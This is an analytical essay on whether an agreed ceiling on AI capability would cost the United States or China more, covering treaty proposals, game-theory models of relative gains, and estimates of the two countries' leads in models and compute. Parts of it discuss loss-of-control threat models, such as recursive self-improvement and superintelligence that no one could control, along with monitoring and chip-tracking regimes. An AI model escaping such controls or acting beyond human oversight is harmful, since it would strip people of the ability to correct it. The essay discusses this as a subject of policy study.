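# What a ceiling on AI capability would cost the United States and China

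## What a capability ceiling is and where the two countries stand

A capability ceiling is an agreed level of ability that no artificial intelligence (AI) system may exceed while the agreement lasts. No such agreement exists. The most detailed proposals make the United States and China the founding parties, because companies in those countries do most of the world's leading AI development. The two countries start from different positions, so one could give up more than the other under the same limit, and each government would want to know which before signing.

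The *frontier* means the most capable AI systems that exist at a given time, and it moves whenever a developer builds a better one. *Compute* means the chips, data centers and electricity that developers use to train and run AI. To train a model, a developer processes enormous amounts of data on thousands of specialized chips, often for months. Running the finished model to answer customers' requests, which engineers call *inference*, also takes chips. A treaty can restrict training without restricting inference, and that choice would greatly affect who keeps making money from AI.

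*Superintelligence* is AI that greatly exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. Nobody has built it, and most people who propose a ceiling want to stop anyone from building it for at least some years. They expect AI systems to take over AI research before long, with each generation designing a better one within months, and they doubt that anyone could control the resulting AI.

A ceiling fixes a final level of capability, while *pacing* only slows the rate at which capability advances. Readers often confuse the two. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, published a proposal called Plan A in July 2026, and Axios' *First look* (2026) summarized it as slowing everything down. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, replied that this was not technically wrong but invited an obvious misreading. Plan A does slow AI progress, but it also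 stops it at a chosen level.

A better example of pacing alone is the waiting period that Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American developer Anthropic, proposed in November 2026. A company would wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger new model to help build its successors. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Eli Lifland (2026) modeled the effect on the generous assumption that the wait began in January 2027 and covered every small improvement. He found that this would delay full automation of AI research by about two months, with a wide margin of error. A rule like this slows development but never requires the leading country to stop, so the follower has no fixed level of capability to reach.

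A halt to all AI work would go much further than a ceiling, since it would close the services people already use along with the laboratories. Even researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit that has warned about superintelligence for many years and is among the strictest voices in this debate, do not go that far. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) considered decommissioning the world's AI chips and the supply chain behind them. A country that wanted to cheat might then need a decade or more to rebuild, which would give others plenty of time to intervene. They decided against it so that people could keep using existing models.

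### Where the limit sits and how long it lasts

AI capability has no accepted unit of measurement, so a ceiling has to be defined by a proxy. Scher and colleagues use the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that go into training a model. Under their draft, the United States and China lead a coalition of states and are the first members of its governing council. Nobody in the coalition may carry out a training run of more than 10²⁴ operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs need neither.

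That ceiling is low enough that developers in both countries would have to work at a smaller scale than they had already reached by 2025. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took roughly 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10²⁴. Scher and colleagues chose a low ceiling out of caution, because no one knows what scale of training produces a dangerous system and they think setting it too high would be far worse than setting it too low.

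A limit on operations alone would not contain capability for long, because researchers keep finding ways to reach the same capability with fewer operations. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the operations needed for a given level of capability fall by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations today would take 81 (3⁴) times fewer in four years, or about 1.2 × 10²², which is barely above the line where monitoring begins. This is why the draft also bans research that would advance general AI toward superintelligence or weaken the inspectors' methods. Governments would police the ban through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because perhaps only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do such research. Governments would also track chips, and no one could keep more than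 the equivalent of 16 H100s (a leading Nvidia chip; 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025) outside a monitored facility.

The draft has no end date. Scher and colleagues say the halt could last decades and suggest conditions for lifting it: a track record, over years, of solving problems in alignment (the work of making AI systems reliably pursue what people intend), agreement among experts that the methods work, strong controls on misuse, and a single development project under global monitoring. They think a five-year pause might cut the risk substantially but might also be too short.

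Plan A has a higher ceiling and a more complicated schedule. It comes from the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (2026), a year-by-year scenario of what its writers think governments should do. In the scenario, the United States and China reach a deal in 2029, a year before superintelligence would otherwise have arrived. According to *A Short Summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, the countries first declare their computing power and stop all new training runs while negotiators settle the rules. Training resumes in the early 2030s under what Scott Alexander (2026), in *Introducing Plan A*, describes as a moving ceiling, which both countries raise at the same time and at the same rate.

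Around 2035 they stop raising the ceiling. By then AI has reached the level that the AI Futures Project calls "top-expert-dominating". Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the scenario's writers, described this to 80,000 Hours as AI that matches a top human expert in basically every profession (*AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, 2026). In the scenario, the pause lasts until 2040, when alignment researchers, most of them AIs by that point, have made enough progress for development toward superintelligence to resume. The pause has no fixed end date, so it can continue indefinitely if researchers have not solved alignment by then.

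The two ceilings are far apart. Scher and colleagues want to stop before AI can automate AI research. Plan A would stop well beyond that, at a level where, by Lifland's definition, AI can do nearly all white-collar work. In the scenario, only 8% of Americans still have jobs by 2036–37. Almost everything that economists and generals hope to gain from AI in the next decade lies between the two levels, so a government's estimate of what a ceiling would cost could vary greatly depending on which one it had in mind.

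Much of the disagreement is about how long a treaty would last. Alexander points to the START agreements on nuclear weapons, which lapsed after a few decades, and the nuclear deal with Iran, which lasted barely two years. If a deal on AI is likely to break down, it makes sense to use the time to build better AI safely and use it for alignment work. Someone who expects the deal to last, or who thinks expert-level AI is already too dangerous to build, will prefer the low ceiling. Lifland, who worked on Plan A, would prefer either kind of deal to a race.

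### What stays permitted

Neither proposal would end the AI business. Under the draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, companies and governments could still:

- run existing models for customers, in monitored data centers
- train small models freely, and medium-sized ones with approval and by approved methods
- develop AI for particular safe uses, such as self-driving cars
- make and install new AI chips, provided inspectors can follow where they go.

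A company that already owns a strong model and the data centers to run it would keep its revenue, at least for a while. It would lose the next model and the value investors had placed on expecting one. Scher and colleagues concede that their plan would impose costs on industry and financial markets. Companies that build products on top of existing models would lose much less. Kokotajlo guesses that even if AI stopped improving today, the next twenty years would bring a change on the scale of the internet as businesses worked out what current models can do. He reasons that firms have had little time to explore such new tools.

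Plan A is less restrictive. Existing developers, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek, continue to train and sell models, and data centers that serve customers keep their privacy. While AI capability is held at expert level, companies may still run more and more copies of their AIs. The only limit is a system of tradable permits for computing power and robots, which governments in the scenario adopt to hold economic growth to about one doubling a year. Mowshowitz, who is sympathetic to the plan, finds its economic projections too optimistic, though not crazy, and thinks the plan would remain viable even if the boom were much smaller.

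In return, developers have to publish how they train their models, including the activity logs of the training data centers, though they may keep the trained models themselves private. Rivals can then copy the methods, and dozens of companies around the world reach the same level. Kokotajlo expects AI to become a commodity, with many equivalent products competing for customers. Developers could then no longer charge much for having the best model, and the profits would presumably move to whoever had the most chips, the cheapest power or the most customers.

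Under the plan, each side would also build its new data centers where the other could seize them, with American ones in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada, so that neither could keep the extra computing power if the deal collapsed.

### Common ceiling and freeze in place

A *common ceiling* is a single limit on AI capability that applies to both countries. It is set above the follower's current level, so the follower may keep advancing until it reaches the limit, while the leader gets there first and has to wait.

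A *freeze in place* stops each country where it stands. Whatever gap separates them on the day it takes effect stays open.

Plan A is a common ceiling, since one of its stated principles is to let other companies and countries catch up. The draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute sets the same training limit for everyone, as a common ceiling would, but in practice it comes closer to a freeze. The limit is below what both countries have already done, and the research ban blocks the other route to greater capability, so each country would be left with roughly the models it has. Scher and colleagues nevertheless count the loss of the American technological lead among the draft's drawbacks. That can be true even under a near-freeze, because American companies would keep their better models but lose the chance to improve them, and a lead in AI has so far been valuable mainly because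 its owner could keep renewing it.

### The two national positions

American companies build the most capable models and have far more computing power, but they lead the best Chinese developers only by months. China's government has focused more on adoption. Its AI Plus policy aims to bring AI into factories, hospitals, farms and public offices, and the country's manufacturing base gives it many places to use the technology. But American companies also sell AI to businesses of every kind, and Chinese laboratories are trying hard to reach the frontier.

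## What it means for one country to lose more

A government deciding whether to sign a ceiling has to compare the future with the agreement to the future without it. A country's *cost* is its expected payoff without a deal minus its expected payoff under the ceiling. An expected payoff is the average payoff across all possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. If the cost is negative, the country gains from the deal. One country loses more than the other when its cost is higher, which can happen even when both countries gain.

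### The alternative is a race

How much a country would lose under a ceiling depends on what would happen without one. American companies might widen their lead, Chinese companies might close it, or someone might build a system that nobody can control. Today's conditions are the only baseline anyone can observe, but measured against them, a freeze in place would lose the United States nothing, because it would keep its current lead. Scher and colleagues count the lost American lead against their own draft, but it is a real loss only to the extent that the United States would have kept that lead in a race.

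Nobody knows what the race would look like. Segal, in *The AI Balance of Power*, argues that AI's influence on geopolitics will depend on how the technology develops. If progress continues as many leaders of frontier laboratories expect, superintelligence could arrive within three to five years. Jake Sullivan, a former American national security adviser, and Tal Feldman describe eight possible worlds in *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, a *Foreign Affairs* essay reposted by the website Kritik Bakis. The worlds combine two possible answers to each of three questions: whether AI will go on to superintelligence or level off, whether rivals can easily copy breakthroughs, and whether China is really racing for the frontier or plans to imitate later.

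Which country loses more from a ceiling depends on how far AI will advance and how easily latecomers can copy it. If AI is heading for superintelligence and is hard to copy, the winner of a race might take nearly everything, so the country more likely to win gives up the most by stopping. If copying is easy, the United States would give up a lead it could not have held for long. If progress levels off by itself below the limit, both countries lose almost nothing beyond the trouble of inspections, because the ceiling forbids nothing that anyone could have done.

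Public arguments about slowing down often use a different comparison, in which one country stops while the other carries on. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, keeps the cases apart. Gan, an economist, models an agreement between a leading and a following AI power and gives each country four possible payoffs. In Gan's illustrative numbers, a country gets:

- 3.2 if it advances while its rival waits
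- 2.5 if both pause
- 1.0 if both race
- 0.6 if it waits while its rival advances.

People who warn that restraint would hand victory to the other side are referring to the 0.6. If both countries obey a pause, the loss is 1.0 minus 2.5, or −1.5, which is a gain.

### Absolute and relative loss

A country suffers an *absolute loss* if it is worse off under the ceiling than it would have been in a race. It suffers a *relative loss* if its position falls compared with its rival's, whatever happens to its own total. Suppose a race would leave the United States with 6 units of whatever it values and China with 4, while a ceiling would leave them with 8 each. Under the ceiling, the United States would gain 2 units but lose its 2-unit lead.

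Miller (2024), in *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point*, thinks the distinction between absolute and relative gains confuses more than it clarifies, because when two states divide a good, their gains are always relative. Miller's example is a settlement between India and China that accepted the status quo. China kept what it had, India got less than it wanted, and the goodwill that followed did not change the division.

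This is a fair warning, but a ceiling would affect two kinds of goods. Both countries benefit from avoiding a catastrophe, and one country's benefit doesn't reduce the other's. Influence over a world with powerful AI is much closer to Miller's case, since more for one country means less for the other. A government could easily become safer from catastrophe under a ceiling but lose influence.

### When states refuse a deal that helps both

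Political scientists have long disputed whether a government would turn down an absolute gain to avoid a relative loss. No authority stands above states to enforce their bargains or protect the weaker party, a condition scholars call *anarchy*. The American theorist Kenneth Waltz argued in 1979 that insecure states must therefore ask of any joint gain, "Who will gain more?" If the gain splits two to one, the state with the larger share may use it to damage or destroy the other.

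Grieco (1988), in *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation*, put this realist view into a formula:

U = V − k(W − V)

U is the value a state places on a deal, V is its own payoff, W is its partner's payoff, and k measures how much the state minds a gap in the partner's favor. If k is zero, the state considers only its own payoff. Grieco thinks k is always above zero, and is higher when the partner is a long-term adversary, when the matter concerns security, when the state's own relative power is declining, and when the partner could easily turn its gains into power. All of these conditions arguably hold for AI between the United States and China.

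Grieco also argued that all states fear that another will get ahead, and called them "defensive positionalists" for this reason. Some may also want the highest rank, but Grieco rejected the common reading of realism in which every state does. A government could therefore refuse a ceiling without wanting to dominate its rival, simply because it cannot know what the rival would do with a larger share.

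Some historical evidence suggests that states behave this way. Grieco cites studies of the European plan for an economic and monetary union, which broke down between 1972 and 1976. Britain, France, Ireland and Italy worried that they were bearing too much of the burden and that West Germany was getting too much of the gain. These countries were partners, several were allies, and none feared a German attack.

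Grieco argued against liberal institutionalists, who hold that international institutions can help self-interested states cooperate. They expected such fears to matter only in special cases. Robert Keohane confined them to contests over things like status, and Charles Lipson to security relationships. But an AI ceiling would itself be a security agreement, so even on Lipson's view, such fears would make a deal harder to reach.

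Snidal (1991), in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, showed that how much a state should worry about a partner gaining more depends heavily on the number of countries. When there are only two rivals, any ground one gains on the other is ground the other loses. If there are many, a state that turns down good deals falls behind everyone who accepts them, so it has less reason to worry about any single partner. Snidal also found that this worry matters much less when the situation is not a *prisoner's dilemma*. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither defected.

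Neither of Snidal's reassurances applies very well to AI. JPMorganChase describes the competition as fundamentally a race between two countries, and Gan's four payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma. If its rival pauses, a country gets 3.2 from advancing and 2.5 from pausing. If its rival advances, it gets 1.0 from advancing and 0.6 from pausing. According to Snidal's results, relative gains should obstruct cooperation most in a two-country prisoner's dilemma like this one. The effect would weaken if other countries became serious competitors, because the United States and China would then also have to consider their positions against those countries.

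In the model in Powell (1991), *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory*, states care about the gap because a rival might use its advantage to attack them, even though they don't value being ahead for its own sake. Earlier scholars had mostly attributed the concern to what states want. In Powell's model, the concern is strong when an attacker would lose little by fighting, and it disappears when an attacker would lose too much for war to be worth starting.

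Powell's account implies that the level of the ceiling affects how much it matters who gains more. Nuclear weapons now make a war between the United States and China extremely destructive for both. AI that could disable an enemy's nuclear forces would remove that deterrent, and each government would have good reason to fear even a small gap in AI capability. A ceiling that kept AI below that level would weaken the main reason for worrying about who gained more under it. This depends on where negotiators set the ceiling and on whether both governments believe it will hold.

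Grieco, Powell and Snidal debated each other directly two years later in *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation* (1993). Grieco objected that Snidal's assumptions let him avoid the realist argument. He found Powell's model constructive but thought it left out other reasons why states are sensitive to relative gains. Snidal answered with a further proof that the effect of relative gains shrinks as the number of states grows, even without the assumptions Grieco disliked. By then, none of the three argued that relative gains always matter or that they never do.

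Arms control supports this middle position. Grieco wrote in 1988 that liberals who wanted to prove their theory under the hardest conditions should study military dealings between East and West. The United States and the Soviet Union did limit their strategic weapons, as Gan points out, though such agreements are rare. So adversaries can accept a deal in which one of them gains more, but it isn't safe to assume they will.

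### The argument that the United States loses more

The case for a larger American loss rests on four premises:

1. In a race, the United States would turn its lead in frontier AI into lasting power.
2. That advantage lies above the ceiling, in systems more capable than the limit allows.
3. China's advantages lie below the ceiling, in manufacturing and adoption, and the agreement would leave them alone.
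4. Governments judge a deal by their position relative to their rival.

If all four are true, a ceiling ends the contest the United States is winning and leaves the one in which China is strong. The United States would then refuse the deal, perhaps even if it would make the country safer and richer.

Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, comes close to this argument. Leavy sees two ways to win. A country can reach superintelligence first, or it can build the open-weight models (which anyone may download and run) that the rest of the world depends on. As evidence that China already leads in the second, Leavy cites Qwen, a Chinese model that users downloaded three billion times in six months. Leavy was criticizing Dario Amodei's call for American companies to slow down, so the piece is mostly about the United States holding back while China does not. A ceiling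 on both countries would remove that imbalance, but it would also keep both from superintelligence and leave the competition over open-weight models, where Leavy thinks China is ahead.

Several analysts support the premise about China. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* describes China as competing "on a different axis", with cheap open-weight models that are close to the frontier and a strong position in device manufacturing and wireless networks. It attributes this largely to American export controls, which limit the chips China can buy. According to the Stimson Center's *America is Running the Wrong AI Race*, China may already be years ahead in using AI in factories, ports, power grids and hospitals.

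The first two premises are more doubtful. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) asks how a marginal advantage in frontier models becomes military domination, and why it should outweigh manufacturing, energy, alliances and engineering talent. If that advantage does not outweigh them, the United States has less to lose by giving it up. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) argues that the real American edge is having about nine times as much AI compute as China, and that a research lead of a few months matters much less. Parrack is writing about pacing, but a limit on capability would not by itself remove a compute advantage either. A country can use extra chips to run more copies of the models the limit allows.

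### The argument that China loses more

The opposite argument begins from a different forecast of the race:

1. The United States is ahead, but China is closing the gap.
2. If the race continued, China would draw level or overtake.
3. A ceiling would stop China's climb.
4. The United States would therefore keep a primacy that it was about to lose.

Qi (2026) collected versions of this view from Chinese experts in *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict*, an article for the Chinese state-run newspaper *Global Times*. Ma Jihua, a telecommunications analyst, said that a leader who finds it harder to stay ahead wants everyone else to slow down. As evidence that the gap is closing, Qi cites Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, in which the performance difference between the best American and Chinese models was 2.7%.

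Ma and the other experts were reacting to American calls for a slowdown, and Amodei's call came with a request for tighter controls on chip exports to China. They had good reason to be suspicious of that combination, since it would slow China whether or not the United States slowed down. A treaty binding both countries would not necessarily do the same. Freezing each country at its current level would stop China's progress immediately, but a common ceiling would let China keep advancing until it reached the limit.

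The two arguments are therefore often about different treaties. A larger American loss is more plausible under a common ceiling, and a larger Chinese loss under a freeze. The arguments also make contradictory forecasts about the race, since one expects the United States to keep its lead and the other expects it to lose it. But each government may believe the forecast that favors its own side, in which case both would think they were giving up more.

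The next two sections test whether the American advantage lies above a ceiling and whether the Chinese one lies below it. "Catching up and cheating under a ceiling" covers how quickly China would catch up. Neither argument counts the protection from catastrophe that both countries would get, which can matter more than all the other premises together.

### A worked example

Gan's model makes it possible to weigh that protection against a lost lead. Each country's payoff is:

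survival chance × (1 + share × 4) − cost

The survival chance is the probability of avoiding a catastrophe, such as a permanent loss of control over AI, that would wipe out everything of value to both countries. The 1 is what a country gets from surviving, apart from any advantage over its rival. The 4 is the value of full strategic control, and the share is the fraction of that control the country gets. The cost covers developing AI or waiting. Gan has no evidence for the 1 and the 4 and calls them illustrative, so the results can show how the parts interact but cannot predict what either government would gain.

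Gan sets the catastrophe risk at 40% in a race and 10% in a mutual pause, and each country's spending at 0.8 in a race and 0.2 in a pause. If each country has half of the control in both cases, each gains 1.5 from the pause: 0.9 from lower risk and 0.6 from lower spending.

Gan assumes that a country's share of control is the same in a race and in a pause. A country with a larger share therefore gains more from the pause, because a catastrophe would destroy more of what it has. If the United States held 60% of control in both cases, it would gain 1.62 and China would gain 1.38. Being ahead does not by itself make a country lose more from a ceiling. The leader gains less only if the ceiling moves some control to the follower.

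The calculation below adds such a move. The changed shares are an extension of Gan's formula, do not come from Gan's paper, and are no more than an illustration. The United States has 0.6 of control in a race and 0.45 under a ceiling, so China goes from 0.4 to 0.55. In a race, the payoffs are:

- United States: 0.6 × (1 + 0.6 × 4) − 0.8 = 1.24
- China: 0.6 × (1 + 0.4 × 4) − 0.8 = 0.76

Under a ceiling, they are:

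- United States: 0.9 × (1 + 0.45 × 4) − 0.2 = 2.32
- China: 0.9 × (1 + 0.55 × 4) − 0.2 = 2.68

The United States gains 1.08 and China gains 1.92. The United States loses heavily relative to China, going from a lead of 0.48 to a deficit of 0.36, but its own payoff nearly doubles. Lower risk adds 1.02 and lower spending adds 0.60, while its smaller share subtracts 0.54. The United States would do worse than in the race only if its share fell below 0.15.

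Now suppose that a race and a ceiling both carry a 10% risk. The United States still saves 0.60 in spending and loses 0.54 in control, so its gain falls to 0.06, while China gains 1.14. If development also costs the same in both cases, the savings disappear, so the United States loses 0.54 and China gains 0.54.

The last column of the table uses Grieco's k to compare the three cases. It shows how much the United States would have to mind China's larger gain before it refused the deal.

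| Race compared with ceiling | US gain | Chinese gain | United States refuses if k is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% risk against 10%, higher costs | 1.08 | 1.92 | above 1.29 |
| 10% risk in both, higher costs | 0.06 | 1.14 | above 0.06 |
| 10% risk in both, equal costs | −0.54 | 0.54 | any value, even zero |

In the first case, the American government would have to care more about the gap between the two countries' gains than about its own gain to refuse a ceiling. In the second, even slight rivalry would be enough for it to refuse. The same 15 points of control shift between the two countries in both cases, so inequality becomes a reason to refuse only as the shared gain shrinks.

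Using k here may count the same fear twice, since Gan's formula already puts a value on control. Someone following Powell would leave k out and raise the value of control above 4 if a rival's advantage seemed more dangerous. With a 40% race risk, raising that value makes the ceiling more attractive to the United States. Racing gives it a 60% share with a 60% chance of survival, worth 0.36 of full control, while the ceiling gives it a 45% share with a 90% chance, worth 0.405. With a 10% race risk and the original costs, the United States would refuse the ceiling once the value of control passed about 4.4.

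The result therefore depends most on how dangerous the race is. If development costs are equal and the ceiling still carries a 10% risk, the United States gains from a ceiling only if it estimates the risk of the race at more than about 26%. The section "What a ceiling protects each country from" covers the evidence on that risk. These figures also leave out the cost of monitoring, which both countries would have to pay out of their gains.

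If China were the country that expected 0.6 of control in a race and 0.45 under a ceiling, the two countries' results would swap. Both governments could also be optimistic at once. Suppose each expects 0.6 in a race and 0.5 under a ceiling, although their shares in a race cannot add up to 1.2. With a 40% race risk and Gan's costs, each still expects to gain 1.26 from a ceiling and has reason to sign. With a 10% risk and equal costs, each expects to lose 0.36, so both refuse a deal that would leave at least one of them no worse off on any consistent forecast.

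## The American lead in models and computing power

The argument that a ceiling would hurt the United States more than China depends on the American advantage being in capabilities above the limit. But the American lead has several parts, which a ceiling would affect differently. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, a November 2025 essay, divides the competition into compute, the models trained with it, and the applications built on those models. A capability ceiling would limit the models, and its terms would determine whether it also shrinks the advantage in compute.

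### How many months ahead American models are

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, tests Chinese models for the American government. In May 2026 CAISI reported that DeepSeek V4, the most capable Chinese model it had tested, was about eight months behind the leading American models. It used nine benchmarks (standard sets of problems) in cybersecurity, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. CAISI kept the problems in two of the benchmarks private, so developers could not easily have trained their models on those problems. McGuire, in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, also puts the lead at eight months. McGuire ran policy on AI and China at the National Security Council under President Biden and now works at the Council on Foreign Relations.

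Alvin Graylin of the Asia Society thinks the lead is much smaller. In *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, he writes that the gap, once estimated at 12–14 months, has narrowed to two or three, even as Washington tightened its controls on chips. He points out that in April 2026 four of the six most-used models on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models, were Chinese. New Chinese models also scored within a few percent of American ones and cost about a tenth as much. But low prices can make a model popular even if it is months behind.

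The 2.7% difference in Stanford's AI Index cannot be converted into a lead in months. Two models that both solve most of the problems on a test can score a few points apart and still differ greatly on harder work.

In July 2026 the gap seemed to vanish. The Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026), beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at front-end coding (programming what users see on a screen). In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 pointed out that Fable 5 was then 37 days old and GPT-5.6 Sol only seven, and doubted that the benchmarks measured what matters most.

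A week later CAISI and its British counterpart published a test of Kimi K3's ability to attack software. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports results on ExploitBench, in which a model receives a software flaw and has to build a working attack from it. Shen (2026) reported in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that Kimi K3 scored 32.2%, while the top American models averaged 76.2%. NIST cautioned that its estimate of Kimi K3's overall cyber ability was especially uncertain because it came from this one benchmark, which has just 41 tasks. Still, 44 points is a large difference even on a small test, and Kimi K3 showed no such lag in building web pages, where it was level with the best American models.

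By December, Moonshot had released a stronger model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, and two comparisons gave very different impressions of it. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, looked up when a proprietary model had first matched its score on an index that combines many tests, and found that this had happened 93 days before the comparison. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot released the model's weights on November 4, and it grows by a day every day until a better Chinese model appears. Estimates therefore disagree partly because they are made on different dates.

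The other comparison comes from a Chinese commentary, *美国大模型为何再度领先？* ("Why have American models pulled ahead again?") (祁, 2026). On a different index from the same testing company, Artificial Analysis, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 47 and ranked twelfth, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65. The Kimi model had ranked fourth before the company revised its tests in late October. The revised tests include more real software engineering, scientific research, hard reasoning and problems that developers cannot see in advance. 祁, who runs an AI business, thinks the revision exposed a difference that older tests had hidden.

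Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, warn against measuring models from every period with one set of benchmarks, because each benchmark reflects what was difficult when it was written. Chinese developers appear to be closest to American ones on the oldest tests. Dan Wang, writing in the Hoover Institution's *America and China* in November 2026, put the American lead at six to nine months.

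All these comparisons leave out models that the public cannot use. According to Anthropic's *2028* (2026), the company gave its Mythos Preview model only to selected partners in April. Parrack mentions a release that OpenAI canceled over safety concerns in September. The real American lead may therefore be longer than the lead in public models, although Chinese companies can hold models back too. A reasonable estimate of the lead is about three months on broad public tests and six to nine months on the most demanding work.

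These differences matter more when AI is improving quickly. The length of the software tasks that AI can complete doubles about every four months, according to scaling01. At that rate, a model three months ahead can handle tasks about 1.7 times as long, and one eight months ahead, four times as long. A two-year lead would mean tasks 64 times as long.

### How much of China's progress comes from American models

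Chinese developers have kept close to American ones partly through *distillation*, training one model on the outputs of another. Anthropic accuses Chinese companies of opening thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect answers from American models. Graylin replies that developers everywhere distill each other's models and that distillation can't explain most of China's progress, since researchers in China publish more than 40% of the world's AI papers.

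Hsiao (2026), in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models*, describes prominent American developers also building products on Chinese open-weight models. Graylin gives the example of Cursor, an American coding company that adapted Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 and presented the result as its own model.

The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation might also explain why Kimi K3 was so uneven. American companies try to stop their models from helping with cyberattacks, so a developer who trains a model on their answers would get few good examples of hacking.

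*"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026), a post about pacing, divides Chinese capability into a homegrown part, which comes from China's own chips, talent and data, and a part derived from the United States through distillation, smuggled chips, espionage and the use of American models in research. If most of the capability is derived, the United States could lengthen its lead in a race by cutting off access, so a ceiling would deprive it of more than today's gap suggests. If most of it is homegrown, the American lead will probably stay short with or without a ceiling.

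Nobody has measured the two parts separately. "Catching up and cheating under a ceiling" considers what would happen to Chinese progress if American developers stopped.

### What a lead is worth

Anthropic argues that the United States could have a 12-to-24-month lead over China by 2028. It thinks Chinese developers have enough talent, energy and data but too few chips, and that they compensate by smuggling American chips, renting them in other countries, and distilling American models. If Washington stopped all three, Chinese developers would have to rely mostly on chips made in China. American developers would meanwhile use their larger supply of chips to run more experiments and have AI do more of the research, so their lead would keep growing.

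Anthropic describes two futures. In the one it hopes for, China has to wait until 2029 or 2030 for capabilities that American companies release in 2028, and the United States and its allies use that time to secure their computer networks and set international rules. In the other, Chinese models are only a few months behind, and China comes out ahead by putting them to use faster.

Anthropic sells frontier models, and the policies it recommends would hold back competitors who charge far less, so there is good reason to be careful with its forecast. But McGuire, who works at a think tank, arrives at a similar range of 18 to 24 months if the United States tightens its export controls. Neither shows how they calculated their range.

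Anthropic's second future also weakens the claim that a ceiling would do the United States great harm right away. In that future, American companies invent the technology first and still lead by a few months, roughly the lead the United States has now, but the country gets no security advantage from the technology. By Anthropic's account, then, the most valuable thing the United States would lose under a ceiling is the chance to build a much longer lead.

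Anthropic's best example of the value of that longer lead is Mythos Preview, a model that is very good at finding weaknesses in software. With its help, Firefox's developers fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. Anthropic argues that if a Chinese company had built such a model first, Beijing could have used it to break into American infrastructure before anyone had repaired the flaws.

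Graylin draws the opposite lesson from the same model, because OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which anyone could use, soon matched it at cybersecurity. He also points out that armed forces adopt software slowly. The American military can take more than a year to approve a model for classified work, and it reportedly planned operations against Iran with a model that was 20 months old. An eight-month lead is of little use when approval takes that long. Graylin notes that even the American monopoly on nuclear weapons lasted only four years.

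These objections are strong when the lead is a few months in ordinary software, but weaker if AI begins to design its own successors, which researchers call *recursive self-improvement*. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December 2026, identifies the central disagreement as whether complete self-improvement would give the first country to reach it a decisive lead or whether its effects would spread gradually. In the first case, reaching it even three months earlier could largely decide the competition between the two countries.

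Bauschard asks those who expect a decisive lead why they assume the United States would still control AI if it became powerful enough to outweigh manufacturing, alliances and every other source of national strength. The forecasts in which the American lead is most valuable are also those in which the race is most dangerous, so a higher estimate of what the United States would lose under a ceiling usually comes with a higher estimate of the danger the ceiling would prevent.

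### American money at stake

American companies have invested far more than Chinese ones in the expectation that AI will keep improving. According to Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft plan to spend $650 billion in one year. Alibaba, one of the largest Chinese investors in AI, plans to spend about $53 billion over three years. Graylin puts American technology companies' commitments at more than $800 billion a year from 2025 through 2027.

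Cloutier and colleagues wrote in August 2026 that Anthropic alone had annualized revenue of more than $65 billion. They also wrote that investors' main worry is that customers will stop paying extra for the best model once a much cheaper one is good enough. A common ceiling would make this likely.

Shareholders may lose money without a ceiling too. Baker (2026), in *The Silicon Valley-Chinese AI Football Game is Tied 28-28*, points out that Chinese companies typically charge less than a fifth of the American price for the same amount of text, and often less than a tenth. Baker thinks American share prices don't reflect this. If Baker is right, a ceiling would bring forward losses that shareholders would suffer anyway, and only the earlier timing would count as a cost of the agreement.

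Most of the data centers would still be useful under a ceiling. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, November 2026) proposes a limit on the share of compute that companies may spend on making AI more capable. In its example, a company reduces that share from 64% to 19% and increases the share spent on serving customers from 19% to 51%. The company still uses its chips, but it has much more AI to sell, and prices would presumably fall.

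A fall in prices would hurt the owners of AI companies but help the businesses that buy from them, many of which are American, so the United States would lose less than its AI companies would. Even so, Chinese companies have staked much less money on a continuing race than American ones have, and for many of them a ceiling would mean that their most expensive competitors stopped improving.

### The lead in compute

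The compute gap is much wider than the model gap. Parrack puts the ratio of American to Chinese compute at nine to one, and the Hoover Institution puts it at about seven to one. Anthropic cites a study that estimates it would be roughly eleven to one if Washington restricted China's access further. The figures depend on what is counted. For example, Rhodium Group compares the chips installed in the United States with all the compute that Chinese firms can use, including what they rent abroad, which makes the ratio smaller.

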